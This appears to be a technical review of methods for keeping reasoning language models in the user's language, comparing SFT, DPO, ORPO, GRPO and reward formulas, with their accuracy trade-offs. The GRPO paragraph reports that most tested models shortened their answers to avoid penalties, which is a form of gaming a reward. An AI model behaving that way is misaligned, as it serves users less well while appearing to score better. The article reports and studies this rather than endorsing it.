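SFT removed unwanted languages about as well as the new method, but accuracy fell by nearly 8 points. Part of that loss may come from the data, because the SFT models learned to reproduce ready-made answers from a public dataset, while the DPO and ORPO models trained on their own answers. With better reference answers, SFT might have reduced accuracy less.

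The results for Llama 3.1 were weaker than the averages. Across the four languages, its accuracy was 56.0 percent with both DPO and the new method, so training on single tokens gave no accuracy advantage over DPO. In Arabic, the new method made 99.5 percent of Llama's responses free of unwanted languages but lowered accuracy from 56.1 to 53.5 percent, slightly below all three alternatives. On English mathematics problems that required an Arabic solution, accuracy fell from 75 to 65 percent.

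The researchers also tried rewarding whole answers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer earned +1 if it had no unwanted language and −1 otherwise. Three of the four models began writing shorter answers, probably because a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain an error. Training on one token at a time avoids this incentive.

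The new method depends on an error having a clear position and a recognisable script. In these tests, only 9 of the 10,937 detections that the researchers checked were false alarms. But the detector couldn't recognise English in a German answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to extend to faults spread over a whole response.

### The language-consistency reward

Developers often reward reasoning models only for correct answers, which creates a different problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early model, R1-Zero, this way, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning.

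Reinforcement learning can make language mixing more common. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* found that mixed-language solutions scored higher on average than single-language solutions to the same problem. GRPO therefore reinforced the mixed solutions, and mixing increased as training continued.

For its next model, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines as:

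Language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The software adds this reward to the others. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a correct solution entirely in English earns 2 points, a correct one that is 30 percent Chinese earns 1.7, and a wrong one entirely in English earns 1. In a group of these three, the average is 1.57, so GRPO would still reinforce the mixed solution, though less than the correct English one. The reward discourages mixing without making language more important than correctness.

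DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency remained stable during training with the reward but gradually declined without it. The reward left performance on mathematics about the same and slightly lowered it on programming. DeepSeek accepted this decline because people found the reasoning easier to read.

### Does the cost persist in later work?

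The French developer Mistral used a similar reward for its reasoning models. According to *Magistral* (2025), it translated 10 percent of its English training problems into six other languages. A solution earned 0.9 for being correct and an extra 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. Mistral reports that this kept the model in the user's language while maintaining its reasoning performance.

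However, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, Magistral Medium scored 73.6 percent in English and 63.7 to 69.3 percent in the six other languages. Mistral suggests that restricting the reasoning language may have caused this gap, but notes that the starting model had a similar one. Comparing Magistral Medium with a model trained the same way but without the language reward would separate the two explanations.

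*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) makes that comparison for Llama 3.2 3B, using school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. Without a language reward, the share of Ukrainian words in the reasoning fell to almost zero, and accuracy rose sharply. With the reward, the reasoning stayed mostly in Ukrainian, but accuracy improved noticeably less. This is clearer evidence of a trade-off than Mistral's figures, though it comes from one small model.

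Training on examples instead of rewards can also lower accuracy. *When Models Reason in Your Language* reports that further training a 7-billion-parameter model on only 100 or 250 solutions each in Japanese, Thai or Telugu made it reason in the requested language more often but reduced its accuracy. In the same study, forcing a 32-billion-parameter model to use the requested language on AIME problems raised the share of reasoning in that language from 46 to 98 percent and lowered accuracy from 26 to 17 percent. On much easier school problems, accuracy rose from 70 to 72 percent.

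*Logic-RL* (2025) reports the opposite relationship, with language mixing significantly reducing reasoning ability. This association doesn't show that mixing causes errors or that preventing it would improve accuracy, because Wang and colleagues found more mixing on harder problems, where models also make more mistakes.

The strongest challenge to the trade-off is recent. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model called Tiny Aya L2-Thinker to reason in the language of the prompt. They used only supervised training, with three kinds of data mixed together:

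- English reasoning, which provides most of the problem-solving ability
- reasoning translated into 44 other languages, with about 5,000 examples for most of them
- ordinary instructions and answers in 67 languages, without any reasoning

They also trained a version that reasons in English. The table compares the two on prompts in languages other than English.

| Test | Score, English reasoning | Score, prompt-language reasoning | Reasoning in the prompt's language (%), second model |
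|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 18.6 | 11.1 | 94.9 |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| Following instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| Physical common sense | 72.3 | 70.7 | 98.3 |
| Cultural knowledge and reasoning | 42.6 | 39.8 | 93.8 |

Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that reasoning in the prompt's language does little harm outside competition-level mathematics, where the model lost about two fifths of its correct answers. That loss agrees with the earlier results, in which performance fell most on difficult problems. The harm from a language restriction therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, and a single average would be misleading.

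Their other experiments suggest that a model can learn to reason in more languages without getting worse at the ones it already covers. They compared models trained to reason in one, two or ten languages besides English. Accuracy hardly changed, but the models trained on more languages were more likely to reason in the prompt's language, even when that language was absent from the reasoning data.

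Narrower training worked less well. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, which was trained with a reward of 0 if its reasoning and answer were both in the prompt's language and −1 otherwise. A second reward compared its reasoning with English reasoning to protect accuracy. When Mofakhami and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version, it scored 32.6 percent on advanced mathematics, almost three times their own model's score, but only 30 out of 100 on open-ended writing. They attribute the low writing score to narrow training on mathematics in five languages. M-Thinker's base model may also be responsible, because DeepSeek built it on a mathematics model.

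In the same study, Magistral Small, Mistral's smaller reasoning model, reasoned in the prompt's language 72 percent of the time for languages with the most web text and 5 percent for those with the least. Mistral had observed its model reasoning in arbitrary languages after training on just a few, but this result suggests the behaviour doesn't transfer reliably.

### What a ban on foreign words would break

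The Samsung researchers also ran a stricter version of their experiment, in which any English word in a Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese answer counted as an error. Before training, 63 percent of responses passed, compared with 97 percent when the researchers ignored English words. Most of the difference comes from English that may belong in the answer, such as abbreviations, technical terms and section headings.

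| Training | Responses free of English and other unwanted languages (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| SFT | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| Token-Level Policy Optimization | 77.6 | 56.2 |

Using Token-Level Policy Optimization to suppress English lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and more than a fifth of responses still contained an unwanted word. It also hurt performance on tasks entirely in English, lowering the instruction-following score from 69.6 to 65.8 percent. That score had barely changed when the researchers did not suppress English. They attribute the loss to suppressing a language in which the models hold much of their knowledge.

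A strict rule would penalise one answer from the Korean experiments that explains three types of invention, gives the Chinese characters for each Korean term in brackets, and uses "R&D" and "paradigm". Only two thirds of its sentences count as Korean, even under a rule that allows 10 percent foreign words. Yet the Chinese characters might be useful to someone studying patent law, and removing "R&D" would not make the answer clearer.

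Reward formulas differ in how they treat isolated foreign words. DeepSeek's formula deducts 0.001 for one foreign word in a 1,000-word chain of reasoning. Mistral removes code and mathematical notation before checking the language, and the Samsung detector exempts web addresses, units and words that start with a capital letter. A rule that gives zero for any mixing would penalize one foreign term as heavily as a paragraph in the wrong language.

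Even an all-or-nothing rule may fail to prevent mixing if another reward outweighs it. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) combines a score for similarity in meaning with a check for mixed scripts:

Reward = 1.5 × similarity + 1.0 × consistency

The consistency score is 1 for an answer in a single language and 0 for a mixture. The researchers call this check a hard constraint, but a mixed answer with a similarity of 0.9 gets a higher reward (1.35) than a single-language answer with a similarity of 0.2 (1.30). Multiplying the consistency and similarity scores would make the constraint hard, but then a single legitimate foreign word could reduce the reward to zero.

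Training can also teach a model to avoid a language when the user wants it. The Samsung team removed every training prompt containing characters from outside the target language, to exclude translation requests and similar tasks. It also left requests for another language out of one of its consistency tests. This training discourages the model from writing in English even when a Korean speaker asks for an English email, so developers should test such requests separately before release.
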